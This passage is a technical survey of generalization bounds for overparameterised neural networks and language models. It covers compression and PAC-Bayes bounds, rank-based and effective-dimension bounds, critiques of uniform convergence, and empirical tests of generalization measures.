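Suppose that, before collecting any data, we agree on a code in which each string of bits stands for one network and no string is the beginning of another. Under any such code, the values 2^(−k) for strings of length k add up to at most 1. We can therefore give a network with a k-bit description the share 2^(−k), and the bound becomes

test error ≤ training error + √( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

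Apart from constants, the gap is at most √(k/n).

At 32 bits per weight, this is essentially the parameter-counting bound again. With n = 50,000 and δ = 1%, it limits the gap only to 935 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer of 128 units. If a version of the network fits in 10,000 bits, the gap is at most 26 points. The bound falls below 100 points only for descriptions shorter than about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes), which is 0.37 bits per weight at 128 units and 0.0014 at 32,768 units.

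Such short descriptions are possible because the code can include anything fixed in advance. A short seed for a random number generator reproduces all the starting weights, so the description only has to cover what training changed. The description can also be of a slightly different network from the trained one, but the bound then applies to that network and uses that network's training error.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

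Rounding every weight to a fixed number of bits wastes information if some weights hardly matter. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this by using random weights. We choose a probability distribution π over the weights before seeing the data, called the prior, and another distribution Q afterwards, called the posterior. To make a prediction, we draw a network from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

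kl(training error of Q, test error of Q) ≤ ( KL(Q, π) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n − 1).

The two errors are averages over the networks drawn from Q. On the left, kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far apart two error rates are. It is at least 2(q − p)², so the two errors differ by at most the square root of half the right side. On the right, KL(Q, π) is the average of ln(Q/π) over networks drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals π and grows as Q concentrates on networks that are unlikely under π. The term ln(n/δ) accounts for the confidence level and is usually small.

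The proof starts with networks drawn from π. Since π does not depend on the data, their training errors are rarely far from their true errors, and the average of e^(n·kl) over these networks and over training sets is at most about n. Q is chosen after seeing the data, so it could favour the few networks whose training errors are misleading. But the average of any quantity under Q is at most KL(Q, π) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under π, so the choice of Q adds at most KL(Q, π) to the bound on the average of n·kl.

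Compression bounds are a special case of PAC-Bayes bounds. If Q always draws the same network f from a countable set, KL(Q, π) is ln(1/π(f)), which is k ln 2 when f has a k-bit description and π(f) = 2^(-k).

### The first useful values for overparameterised networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used Gaussian distributions for both π and Q. The prior is centred on the starting weights wᵢ⁰ and has the same variance λ for every weight. The posterior has its own centre wᵢ and variance sᵢ for each weight, so

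KL(Q, π) = ½ Σ [ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²/λ + sᵢ/λ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/λ) ].

An unneeded weight can keep the prior's centre and variance, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence in the bound. Holding a weight to within a hundredth of the prior's spread adds about 6 bits, plus a term for any distance the weight moved from the prior's centre. Centring the prior on the starting weights makes the bound depend on the distance from initialisation rather than on the full weight norm.

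They trained ReLU networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then started from the trained weights and adjusted the centres and variances by gradient descent to minimise the bound.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL(Q, π) | Test error of the trained network | Bound on the test error of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 16.1% |
| 1,200 units | 943,000 | 5,977 | 1.8% | 17.9% |
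| 300 and 300 units | 326,000 | 5,791 | 1.5% | 17.0% |
| 600 and 600 units | 832,000 | 6,534 | 1.6% | 18.6% |
| 1,200 and 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 22.3% |

For the first network, KL(Q, π) is about 7,400 bits, or less than one bit for every 60 weights. The right side of the PAC-Bayes bound is 0.094. Q has a training error of 2.8%, so the highest test error that satisfies the bound is 16.1%. The simpler square-root version would give about 24.5%.

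All these bounds are well below the 50% error of guessing, although Q's actual test error was only about 3.4%. For a 600-unit network trained on random labels, KL(Q, π) was 39 times as large and the bound was vacuous. Unlike a count of weights, the method can therefore distinguish a network that learned from one that memorised.

The bound does not reproduce the effect of width. From the narrowest two-layer network to the widest, the number of weights rose about sevenfold and KL(Q, π) rose by 48%. The bound grew much more slowly than the number of weights, but test error stayed flat. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that the true KL value may be much smaller for large networks. Reordering hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, so a wide network has many equivalent weight settings, and a single Gaussian covers only one of them.

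Also, the bound applies only to the randomly perturbed network, not to the trained one. Ledent and colleagues describe a later PAC-Bayes bound by Biggs and Guedj (2022) for networks with one hidden layer, which uses Frobenius norms without an extra factor of the width and is below 100% in various cases. This bound also covers only random networks, and versions for a single fixed network include a factor of the width again. Lei and Xie's non-vacuous bound is not limited to random networks, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer and two categories.

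### Compressing trained networks

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, asked why trained networks should be compressible. They found that random noise added at one layer shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The effect of small errors in the weights shrinks in the same way, so one can replace a layer's weight matrix with a simpler one that has far fewer free parameters. Their bound depends on the number of free parameters in the compressed network and applies only to that network's test error.

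Zhou and colleagues obtained non-vacuous compression bounds for ImageNet networks in the same year. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues restricted training to a low-dimensional subspace of the weights and rounded the coordinates. Those few coordinates and a random seed that generates the subspace are then enough to describe the trained network. They found that large networks could be compressed much further than earlier work had suggested.

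Generalization bounds are harder to prove for language models because the words in a text depend on each other. The simplest remedy is to treat whole documents as independent examples, but this makes the number of examples, n, small. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) obtained non-vacuous document-level bounds, but they had to compress the models more than a hundredfold, which severely damaged the models' predictions.

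They then changed the bound to limit how much the loss would rise on average if, with the contexts in the training text held fixed, each next token were drawn again from the true distribution. Every token now counts as an example, so n is far larger. But the bound does not cover new contexts, and therefore does not directly cover new documents.

### Language models that grow with their data

Finzi and colleagues tightened this bound for models trained with the Chinchilla recommendation of about 20 tokens per weight. They round each weight to b bits. The size of the model in nats (units of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits) per training token is then

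c = (P/n) · b ln 2,

apart from a negligible term. If there are T possible tokens, the expected loss of a slightly altered version of the model is at most

training loss + c ln T + s√c + √(2c) + q.

The first added term is the size per token times ln T, where ln T is the loss from guessing all tokens with equal probability. The next contains s, which measures how much the losses on individual tokens differ from the average loss expected under the model's own probabilities. The term √(2c) accounts for mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions, which keeps the loss on a single token from being arbitrarily large. The last term, q, is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights.

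This bound improves on the earlier one because it uses the measure s. A bound based only on the largest possible loss has a leading term of about ln T · √(c/2). If losses vary little, an average over many tokens is more reliable than in the worst case, and the leading term shrinks to c ln T. With c = 1/9 and ln T = 11, it falls from 2.6 to 1.2.

For a typical model with 50,000 possible tokens and 3 bits per weight, Finzi and colleagues estimate the four terms added to the training loss as 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, which total about 1.8. The training loss is about 2, so the bound on the expected loss is 3.8, well below the loss of 11 from uniform guessing. The bound is still loose, because an increase of 1.8 in the loss would make the correct token about six times less likely.

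They calculated the bound for checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, leaving out the largest because it did not survive rounding. With 4 bits per weight, the two largest terms, c ln T and √(2c), stayed at roughly 1.5 and 0.5, since P/n was about 1/20 for every model. The terms that fell were the smaller ones. Their fit for s was

s = 0.27 + 8337 / P^0.54,

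so between 100 million and 5 billion weights the term s√c falls from about 0.25 to 0.12. The rounding cost q also fell. Larger models thus had smaller bounds on the gap, but most of the bound did not change, and much of the fall in the total came from the lower training loss.

This result requires the data to grow with the model. If the model doubles in size while the text stays the same, c and the main term both double. The bound therefore explains why larger models trained on proportionally more text need not have larger gaps, but not why widening a network on fixed data helps.

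### The information a model takes from its text

Rounding treats every weight alike, so it may greatly overstate how much information a model contains. Finzi and colleagues instead estimated this amount by imagining a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained copies of the model. The sender encodes the first token using the model's current probabilities, and the length of the code equals the loss on that token. Both then train their copies on the token and repeat the process with the next one. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model, and the total length of the message is the sum of the losses during training.

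Encoding the text with the finished model would cost n times the final loss. The difference between the two costs estimates the information in the model. Under the Chinchilla law, only the term B/n^β changes as training proceeds. Its sum over the tokens is about B·n^(1−β)/(1 − β), and subtracting n times its final value leaves

B · β/(1 − β) · n^(1−β).

With β = 0.37, the information grows as n^0.63, so the information per token falls as n^(−0.37). In this calculation, c shrinks with scale even though P/n does not.

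The measured loss curves gave a similar estimate, about 600,000 · √P bits. For a billion weights, that is 19 bits per weight, far more than the 4 bits used in rounding. The estimate falls below 4 bits per weight only at roughly 20 to 30 billion weights, beyond the range tested. At very large sizes, the term √(2c) would dominate the bound, which would then shrink as n^(−β/2).

This calculation is not a strict upper limit on the information, because there may be a shorter way to encode the text using the finished model, in which case the method subtracts too much. It also takes the shape of the loss curve as given. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained this shape, and therefore have not explained why the model contains so little information.

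### Weight matrices of low rank

A more direct way to find unused capacity is to look at the rank of the weight matrices. An h × h matrix has h² entries, but if its rank is r, about 2hr numbers determine it. Ledent and colleagues proved that a network of width h and depth L whose weight matrices all have rank r needs on the order of

h r L²

training examples, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with h²L² for a count of all the weights. One factor of L comes from the number of layers and the other from the precision that a deep network requires. For h = 1,000, r = 20 and L = 5, the requirement falls from 25 million examples to 500,000.

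Trained matrices usually have many small singular values and few that are exactly zero. The proof therefore splits each matrix at a threshold. It counts parameters for the part with large singular values, which has low rank, and uses a norm-based bound for the rest. The resulting bound replaces the rank with a sum in which each singular value is divided by the largest and raised to a power p between 0 and 2. Near p = 0, this sum counts the non-zero singular values. A larger p gives the small ones less weight but introduces a factor that grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms. One can choose p separately for each layer after training.

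Weight decay is one reason to expect low rank. In a network of L linear layers, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given matrix is L times the sum of its singular values raised to the power 2/L. With two layers, a singular value of 0.01 adds a hundredth as much to this minimum as a singular value of 1. With ten layers it adds 40% as much, so keeping many small singular values adds a large penalty.

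The bound grows with width even when the rank r is fixed. Doubling the width h doubles the number of examples needed, so r would have to fall as 1/h to keep the bound constant. In experiments on MNIST, Ledent and colleagues varied the width of three hidden layers from 300 to 700 units. The generalization gap stayed about constant while their bound grew, though more slowly than the earlier bounds they compared it with. They found a similar result for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with fully connected layers of 100 to 1,000 units.

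They had also encouraged low rank deliberately. On MNIST, they placed four linear layers before each hidden layer and used the strongest weight decay that still gave 90% accuracy. The comparison left out constants and logarithmic factors, and they acknowledge the bound is vacuous for large networks. They suggest that a bound using the rank of the layers' outputs could do better, because most research on rank in trained networks finds that these outputs have low rank.

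### The effective dimension of features

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a bound of this kind for fully connected networks. They collect a layer's features, which are its outputs on all n training examples, into a matrix F with one column per example. If these columns vary in only a few directions, most changes to the next weight matrix have no effect on the training outputs.

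The argument begins with a form of PAC-Bayes that applies to the trained network itself. Let Q be the prior restricted to networks whose losses are within about ε of those of the trained network. KL(Q, π) is then ln(1/π(B)), where π(B) is the prior probability of this set, and the gap is at most a constant times

ε + √( ln(1/π(B)) / n ),

plus a small term for the confidence level. A network has a small bound if many others behave almost the same way.

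To estimate π(B), Li and Xu change one layer at a time. For two linear layers, the identity is

W₂′W₁′ − W₂W₁ = W₂′(W₁′ − W₁) + (W₂′ − W₂)W₁.

The identity holds exactly for weight changes of any size, so the weights do not have to stay near their starting values as they must in the kernel limit. A similar identity holds for deep nonlinear networks. In each term, the change in a layer's weights acts on the features that the trained network has learned, and the later layers amplify the result.

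Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of FFᵀ, multiplied by a factor for this amplification, and let R be the size of the weights. A direction counts only if λ_k R² is at least nε²/2, since changing the weights along any other direction hardly affects the outputs. The number of directions that count is the effective rank. The effective dimension also takes into account how precisely the weights must be set along each of them:

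d_eff = ½ Σ ln( 8R²λ_k / (nε²) ),

where the sum runs over the directions that count.

For a layer with h_in inputs and h_out units, suppose the features occupy r directions. Each unit then has r weights that matter, or r·h_out in total. But the prior cannot know in advance which directions training will use, and specifying them takes about another r·h_in numbers. In simplified form, the bound is therefore

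test loss − training loss ≲ √( (1/n) Σ (h_in + h_out) · d_eff ),

where the sum runs over the layers and leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units has 16.8 million weights. If its input features occupy 12 directions, it adds only about 98,000 to the sum before logarithms.

### What the training data can reveal

Li and Xu proved two versions of this bound. The first requires limits on how strongly the later layers amplify changes, but it does not assume that the features have low rank or that training behaves in a particular way. Its eigenvalues come from the features of both the training examples and the whole population of possible examples. The distribution of that population is unknown, so this version cannot be calculated from the training data.

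The second version uses only the training features but requires an additional condition on the features of new examples. In the directions that count, these may be at most a constant factor larger than the training features. In the remaining directions, where the training features are close to zero, they must stay below a constant multiple of the cutoff.

Li and Xu have not proved that trained networks satisfy this condition, and they present it as an open problem. The condition is strong because it must hold simultaneously for every setting of the weights within a norm limit. A network large enough to memorise its data could have a hidden unit that is inactive on every training example but active on most other inputs. Unless the norm limit excludes such settings, the condition probably fails for very large networks.

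### Measured values as networks grow

Li and Xu calculated the second version for fully connected networks with nine hidden layers, trained on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always had 2,048 units, and the other seven had between 64 and 4,096. They trained all the networks with the same weight decay, and every network's training error was at most 0.02%. The total in the table is the sum over layers of size times effective dimension, including small logarithmic terms.

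| Width of the last seven hidden layers | Weights | Generalization gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 million | 2.05% | 64.3 million |
| 128 | 6.2 million | 1.87% | 61.0 million |
| 256 | 6.7 million | 1.91% | 55.9 million |
| 512 | 8.4 million | 1.86% | 53.2 million |
| 1,024 | 14.2 million | 2.15% | 52.7 million |
| 2,048 | 35.2 million | 1.60% | 49.7 million |
| 4,096 | 114.9 million | 2.10% | 48.0 million |

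The total fell by a quarter as the number of weights grew about nineteenfold, whereas an estimate of the VC dimension rose from 0.9 billion to 21 billion. But the generalization gap showed no clear trend, so there was no improvement for the falling total to explain. The bound is also vacuous. With n = 60,000 training images, the square root of total/n is about 33 for the narrowest network and 28 for the widest, before any constants. The total is smaller than the number of weights only at the largest width.

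The effective ranks suggest that the fall in the total was not caused by wide networks using fewer directions. Some layers were strongly compressed, and in the widest network the last five hidden layers had effective ranks of 12 to 15 out of 4,096. But in the narrowest network, those layers already had effective ranks of only 13 to 20 out of 64. The ranks hardly fell while the layers became 64 times as wide, so size times rank rose. Summed over the whole network, it grew from about 14.7 million to 17.7 million.

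The total must therefore decline because of the logarithms in the effective dimension. These depend on the weight norms and on ε, which Li and Xu chose separately for each network to minimise the bound. The total excludes the other part of the bound, ε itself, so comparing totals across widths does not fully compare the bounds.

On CIFAR-10, Li and Xu varied depth instead of width, using standard residual networks with 20 to 110 layers. The gap fell from 7.5% to 5.8%, and the total fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, after a small rise at 32 layers. Here the bound does follow the trend in the gap, but it remains vacuous, at about 13 for the shallowest network and 7 for the deepest. They calculated it by treating the convolutional networks as fully connected.

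The ranks in this experiment are hard to interpret as compression of learned features. To save memory, Li and Xu used an approximation that limits the measured rank to one eighth of a layer's dimension, and every layer they list for the 20-layer network reached that limit. The effective rank of the input images was 384 in the 20-layer network and zero in the 56-layer one. Since both networks received the same images, the difference must come from the cutoff, not from anything the deeper network learned.

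## Whether uniform bounds can explain the trend

Most of the bounds above rest on uniform convergence, a guarantee that holds for every function in a set at once. Theorists have tried to make the set small enough for a useful guarantee, for example by limiting the distance from initialisation. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, questioned whether any choice of set could work. They first checked whether the bounds fall as the training set grows.

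### Norms that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST training sets of different sizes n, updating the weights after each image. To keep the networks comparable, they stopped training once 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), or by almost two thirds for a tenfold increase in n. But the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to n. Two bounds that contain these norms, one of them from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, therefore grew at least as fast as n^0.68, or almost fivefold for a tenfold increase in n, even though both have √n in the denominator.

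Measuring distance from another reference point would probably not help. Networks that started from the same weights but trained on different samples ended up further apart as n grew, and so did networks trained on the same sample in a different order.

The result depends on the batch size. With batches of 32 images, the bounds did fall, as n^(−0.23), but test error fell faster, as n^(−0.44). For a fixed training set, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the noisier updates move the weights further without changing the predictions much.

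### A linear classifier with good predictions and no good bound

These bounds might fail only because they use the wrong norms. To rule this out, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which uniform convergence fails for every choice of set.

Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, and its label y is plus or minus one. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it reveals the label. The noise part z is Gaussian with variance 32/D in each coordinate. Its squared length is about 32, and it is unrelated to the label. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each training example, increasing y times the output. It ends with

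signal weights = 2nu and noise weights = Σ yᵢzᵢ.

The signal then contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the output on any example. The noise's contribution depends on whether the example was in the training set.

| Example | Signal contributes | Noise contributes | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4y | About 32y | Correct |
| New example | 4y | A random number of size about 32√(n/D) | Almost always correct if D is much larger than n |
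| Training example with z replaced by −z | 4y | About −32y | Wrong |

With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the random number has a typical size of 1, so the test error is about 0.004%. Yet if we reverse the noise in the training set, the classifier gets every example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is just as likely to be drawn as the original.

A uniform guarantee may fail on a share δ of training sets, but on all the others it must hold for every classifier in the chosen set. The smallest useful set contains only the classifiers that gradient descent outputs on those other training sets. If δ is at most a quarter, the guarantee holds on both a training set and its reversed version with probability at least one half. Most training sets lead to a classifier that has test error below ε but misclassifies the whole reversed set, so the guarantee must hold on both sets in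 at least one such pair. It must therefore cover that classifier on the reversed set, where its error is 100%. This differs from its test error by more than 1 − ε, so the bound must also exceed 1 − ε.

Removing more classifiers from the set does not help, because the remaining ones can all have test error below ε already. An ordinary norm bound is also vacuous, because it only limits the Rademacher complexity divided by the margin to about 0.94 for every n, given weights of length 6√n, inputs of length about √32 and training margins of about 36.

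Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radius 1 for one category and 1.1 for the other. Test error fell about as fast as 1/√n. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. This again gives a data set as likely as the original, but the network misclassified all of it.

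Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions near the training examples. The distortions hardly affect test error, because new examples rarely fall on them, but they prevent uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. This might also explain why the most successful bounds apply to compressed or randomly perturbed networks, in which the distortions may be weaker.

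### What the example leaves open

The argument is about two-sided guarantees, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. In the linear example, the classifier does badly on a sample and well on new data, which is the harmless direction. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that guaranteeing good predictions only requires showing that bad classifiers rarely do well on the training set, which a one-sided guarantee could do. Such a guarantee holds trivially for the classifiers in the example, since their test errors are all below ε, but we know this only from analysing the classifier directly. Nagarajan and Kolter say that existing techniques bound both directions and are hard to make one-sided. They also show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one direction,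 are nearly vacuous in their examples.

Their results also leave open the possibility that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. They do not apply to methods that avoid uniform convergence, such as those based on how little the trained network changes when one training example changes.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, explain generalization by stability. Gradient descent moves the weights along the average of the per-example gradients. Suppose four training examples share one feature, and each also has its own. The average gradient is then four times as strong along the shared feature as along any of the others, so training mostly learns the shared one, and replacing a single example changes little. If there is no shared feature, training has to fit each example separately, as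 it does with random labels. This kind of stability depends on the data, unlike the worst-case stability that Zhang and colleagues ruled out. It explains why real and random data give different results, but it doesn't explain the effect of width.

In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan later estimated test error from unlabelled data. This method gives precise values without any measure of complexity, but an accurate estimate does not by itself explain why the error is low.

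### A nearby substitute predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, responded by applying uniform convergence to a different predictor that behaves much like the learned one. If f is the learned predictor and q the substitute, then

test(f) − train(f) = [test(f) − test(q)] + [test(q) − train(q)] + [train(q) − train(f)].

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle bracket. The substitute may fit the training set worse than f, as long as one can calculate the difference in fit separately.

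One example resembles the linear classifier. The inputs are strings of 100 random bits, and the label says whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is right on every string except the opposites of its training strings, which have every bit flipped. These opposites almost never appear in new data, but a sample made up of them is as likely as the training sample itself, and the classifier gets every string in it wrong, so uniform convergence fails. The substitute discards the first k bits of each training string and replaces them with random bits each time it classifies something. It then gets a given opposite wrong with probability only about 2^(−k). For 1,000 training strings, discarding 20 of the 100 bits is enough to bound the original classifier's test error at about 1.4%.

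In minimum-norm regression, the substitute is the solution that training would have found on noiseless labels. Negrea and colleagues prove that uniform convergence holds for these substitutes under the conditions of the benign overfitting theorem. The last bracket approaches the noise variance s² instead of zero, because f fits the noise and the substitute does not. Uniform convergence therefore explains only part of the result, and showing that fitting the noise is harmless still takes a separate calculation.

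### A guarantee for interpolating predictors only

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, kept the same learned predictor but required the guarantee to cover only linear predictors that fit every training example exactly. This excludes the problem case in the linear example, where a predictor with low test error does badly on the sample.

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with average squared length T. For large n, they proved that every interpolating predictor with weights of length at most B satisfies approximately

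test error ≤ B²T/n,

where the test error is the expected squared error, including the noise. The bound has no constant in front, which is essential. Even the best predictor has an error of s², so a bound with an extra factor of two could never show that an interpolating predictor comes close to the best.

Fitting the noise requires weights with a squared length of about s²n/T when the inputs vary in enough directions. Substituting this for B² in the bound gives exactly s², and a further term for the signal vanishes under conditions slightly more general than those of the benign overfitting theorem. The bound also covers other interpolating predictors, and rises by only 21% if the weights are 10% longer than necessary. This supports the view that the small norm itself matters, rather than some other property of the minimum-norm solution. Koehler and colleagues point out that the substitute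 predictor of Negrea and colleagues does not show this.

The bound also follows the trend as features are added. For P independent features of equal size, T equals P. With signal and noise both of strength 1, the formulas for minimum-norm regression give a bound of 12.0 at P/n = 1.1, 3.0 at P/n = 2 and 2.1 at P/n = 10. The corresponding test errors are 11.1, 2.5 and 2.0. A uniform guarantee can therefore reproduce the second descent closely, at least for linear regression on Gaussian data. Koehler and colleagues expect a similar bound to hold for other data, but leave deep networks as a challenge.

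### Bounds that depend only on the learned predictor

Bartlett and Long proved a negative result for the same minimum-norm regression. It applies to any bound on the excess error, however proved, that depends only on the learned predictor, the number of examples n and the confidence level. The bound must also hold for a broad class of distributions and not get much worse when n increases by up to a factor of two. For some Gaussian distributions, the excess error of the minimum-norm solution is at most of order 1/√n, but for most values of n any such bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least one half.

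The proof compares two sources of data. One produces a new Gaussian input every time, in so many dimensions that overfitting is benign. The other first draws a finite pool of such inputs, then picks from it at random, with new label noise each time. If the training set is as large as the pool, about 37% of the pool's inputs appear in it exactly once. The solution reproduces the noisy labels of these inputs. When one of them comes up again in testing, the old noise adds to the new noise, so the expected squared error is twice the noise variance s². The excess error is therefore at least about 0.37s².

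The minimum-norm solution stays the same if we replace repeated inputs with a single example that has their average label. After that, a training set from the pool looks like one from a source that never repeats an input, so the two sources produce each predictor with the same probability. A bound that depends only on the predictor and n must be large for the pool, so it is also large for the other source, where overfitting is benign.

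Koehler and colleagues explain why this does not contradict their theorem. Bartlett and Long rule out bounds that cannot use the fact that the training error is zero and that limit the excess error rather than the gap. Koehler and colleagues' theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, which excludes the finite pool.

### Why no bound is tight in every case

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, extended this kind of argument to other learning methods. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. They proved that if a set of functions can label v points in every possible way, and the training set has at most v/2 examples, then no bound that depends only on the set of functions, the training data and the learned function can be uniformly tight. For many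 combinations of algorithm and data, any such bound differs from the true test error by at least about one eighth.

To see why, suppose the v points are labelled at random. One algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same labelling, which happens to be the true one, so its test error is zero. Another returns a random labelling that agrees with the training examples. It guesses on at least half of the points, so its test error is at least about a quarter. The functions they return cannot be distinguished using only the training data. A bound must therefore assign the same values to both, so it cannot rank the two algorithms, and it misses one of their errors by at least an eighth.

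Including a full description of the algorithm in the bound helps only partly. When there are too few training examples to determine the function, an algorithm that learns some functions well will fail on others that fit the same data. For one problem with 11 categories, Gastpar and colleagues show that any estimate of the test error is wrong by about 0.45 with probability above 0.4, which is not much better than guessing.

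These theorems do not show that a given bound is loose for a given network. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover and whether uniform tightness matters. They advise stating which data or algorithms a bound is meant for. Koehler and colleagues do this by assuming Gaussian inputs, so their bound can be nearly exact.

### Ranking thousands of networks

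Whether a measure tracks generalization in practice is a separate, empirical question. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on convolutional networks. They used three values each for width, depth, batch size, step size, dropout, weight decay and the optimiser, which gave 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000 networks. They trained the networks to the same cross-entropy, about 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone could predict much of the generalization gap.

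They scored each measure by how well it ranked the networks by generalization gap. A score of 1 means the measure ordered every pair correctly, −1 means it ordered every pair incorrectly, and 0 is no better than chance. To separate the effects of the settings, they compared networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results.

| Measure | Score when only width varies | Average over all seven settings |
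|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Path norm | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| A PAC-Bayes bound | −0.09 | 0.36 |
| Number of parameters | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| A bound based on spectral norms | −0.24 | −0.43 |
| The true gap plus random errors of about two points | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The sharpness measure, which is based on how far the weights can move in the worst direction before the training error exceeds 10%, did best overall. The bound based on spectral norms ranked networks the wrong way round for every setting. Distance from initialisation also did badly, even among networks trained without weight decay, although it had fallen with width in the one-hidden-layer networks of 2018.

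The scores for width are hard to interpret because width had little effect on the gap. A ranking that always favours the wider network scores 0.17, which means that the wider network had the smaller gap in only about 59% of pairs. The path norm scores no higher, so its positive score is weak evidence that it captures why width helps.

Averages can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) used 1.6 million comparisons to evaluate 24 of these measures by their performance in the worst experimental conditions instead of on average. Every measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the conditions on house-number images, but none was reliable on both those images and CIFAR-10.

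### Small changes in training

The ranking of a measure can also change with details of training that barely affect the predictions. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer residual network on different numbers of Fashion-MNIST images. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, its path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same step size, the path norm was close to 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Cutting Adam's step size to a tenth returned the path norm to between 100,000 and a million, from which it fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Test error was similar in all three cases.

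Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should depend on the optimiser when the optimiser leads training to a solution with different predictions. But many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the overall size of the weights. For such networks, they prove that a suitable schedule of growing step sizes can make the weights far larger while leaving the function identical at every step. Any measure based on the size of the weights then grows even though the predictions are unchanged.

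A measure can also be stable but uninformative. The number of parameters is perfectly stable, but it increases with width. One PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the optimiser, but had nearly the same value for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Louis also examined the tight compression bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022. The information term hardly changed as they added training examples, and a large part of the bound was the compressed network's training error, which rose towards its test error. They conclude that such a bound may mostly measure the quality of the compression.

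They prefer a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training set. This bound on error was below 100%, and it rose with harder data and fell with more examples. But they calculate the probability in the infinite-width limit without feature learning, so the bound cannot show what happens as a finite network gets wider.

Zhang and Louis ask anyone who proposes a new measure to report how it changes with a different optimiser or step size, harder data, noisier labels, and further training after the network fits its examples.

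### When a falling bound explains the trend

Jiang and colleagues warn that when a bound and test error both fall as width grows, width could cause both declines without the measured quantity affecting generalization. For instance, copying hidden units alone lowers the Frobenius norm of the output weights, so this norm and the test error could fall together for unrelated reasons.

If the bound were close to the actual error, a proof linking the quantity to generalization would show that the agreement between the two curves is more than a correlation. A vacuous bound does not show this. In Li and Xu's experiments, the main term of the bound fell by a quarter while the generalization gap showed no trend.

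The 2018 bound of Neyshabur and colleagues fell with width, as test error did, but this agreement could be a coincidence. Nagarajan and Kolter also calculated the bound's norm term for networks with 50,000 hidden units while varying the number of training examples, n. The term fell only as n^(−0.066), while test error fell as n^(−0.35). Ten times as much data therefore lowered the term by 14% and test error by 55%, so the bound does not account for most of the benefit of more data.

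Nagarajan and Kolter list five requirements for a bound that explains generalization. It should be small, preferably below 100%, and vary with width and depth in the same way as the error. It should apply to the network that training produced, without compression or added noise. It should also rise with the share of random labels and fall with n as fast as the error does. None of the bounds they reviewed in 2019 met all five.

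A more direct test is to change the measured quantity while keeping the width fixed, for example by adding it to the training objective as a penalty. If test error falls, the quantity may well matter. Jiang and colleagues point out that the result is ambiguous if test error does not fall, because the penalty may have made training harder, or gradient descent may already have been keeping the quantity small.

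Even a bound that passes these tests does not explain why wider networks end up with small norms if the norms have to be measured after training. But in minimum-norm regression, theory predicts the norm of the fitted weights from the data and the number of features, and Koehler and colleagues' theorem uses that norm to give a nearly exact bound on the error.
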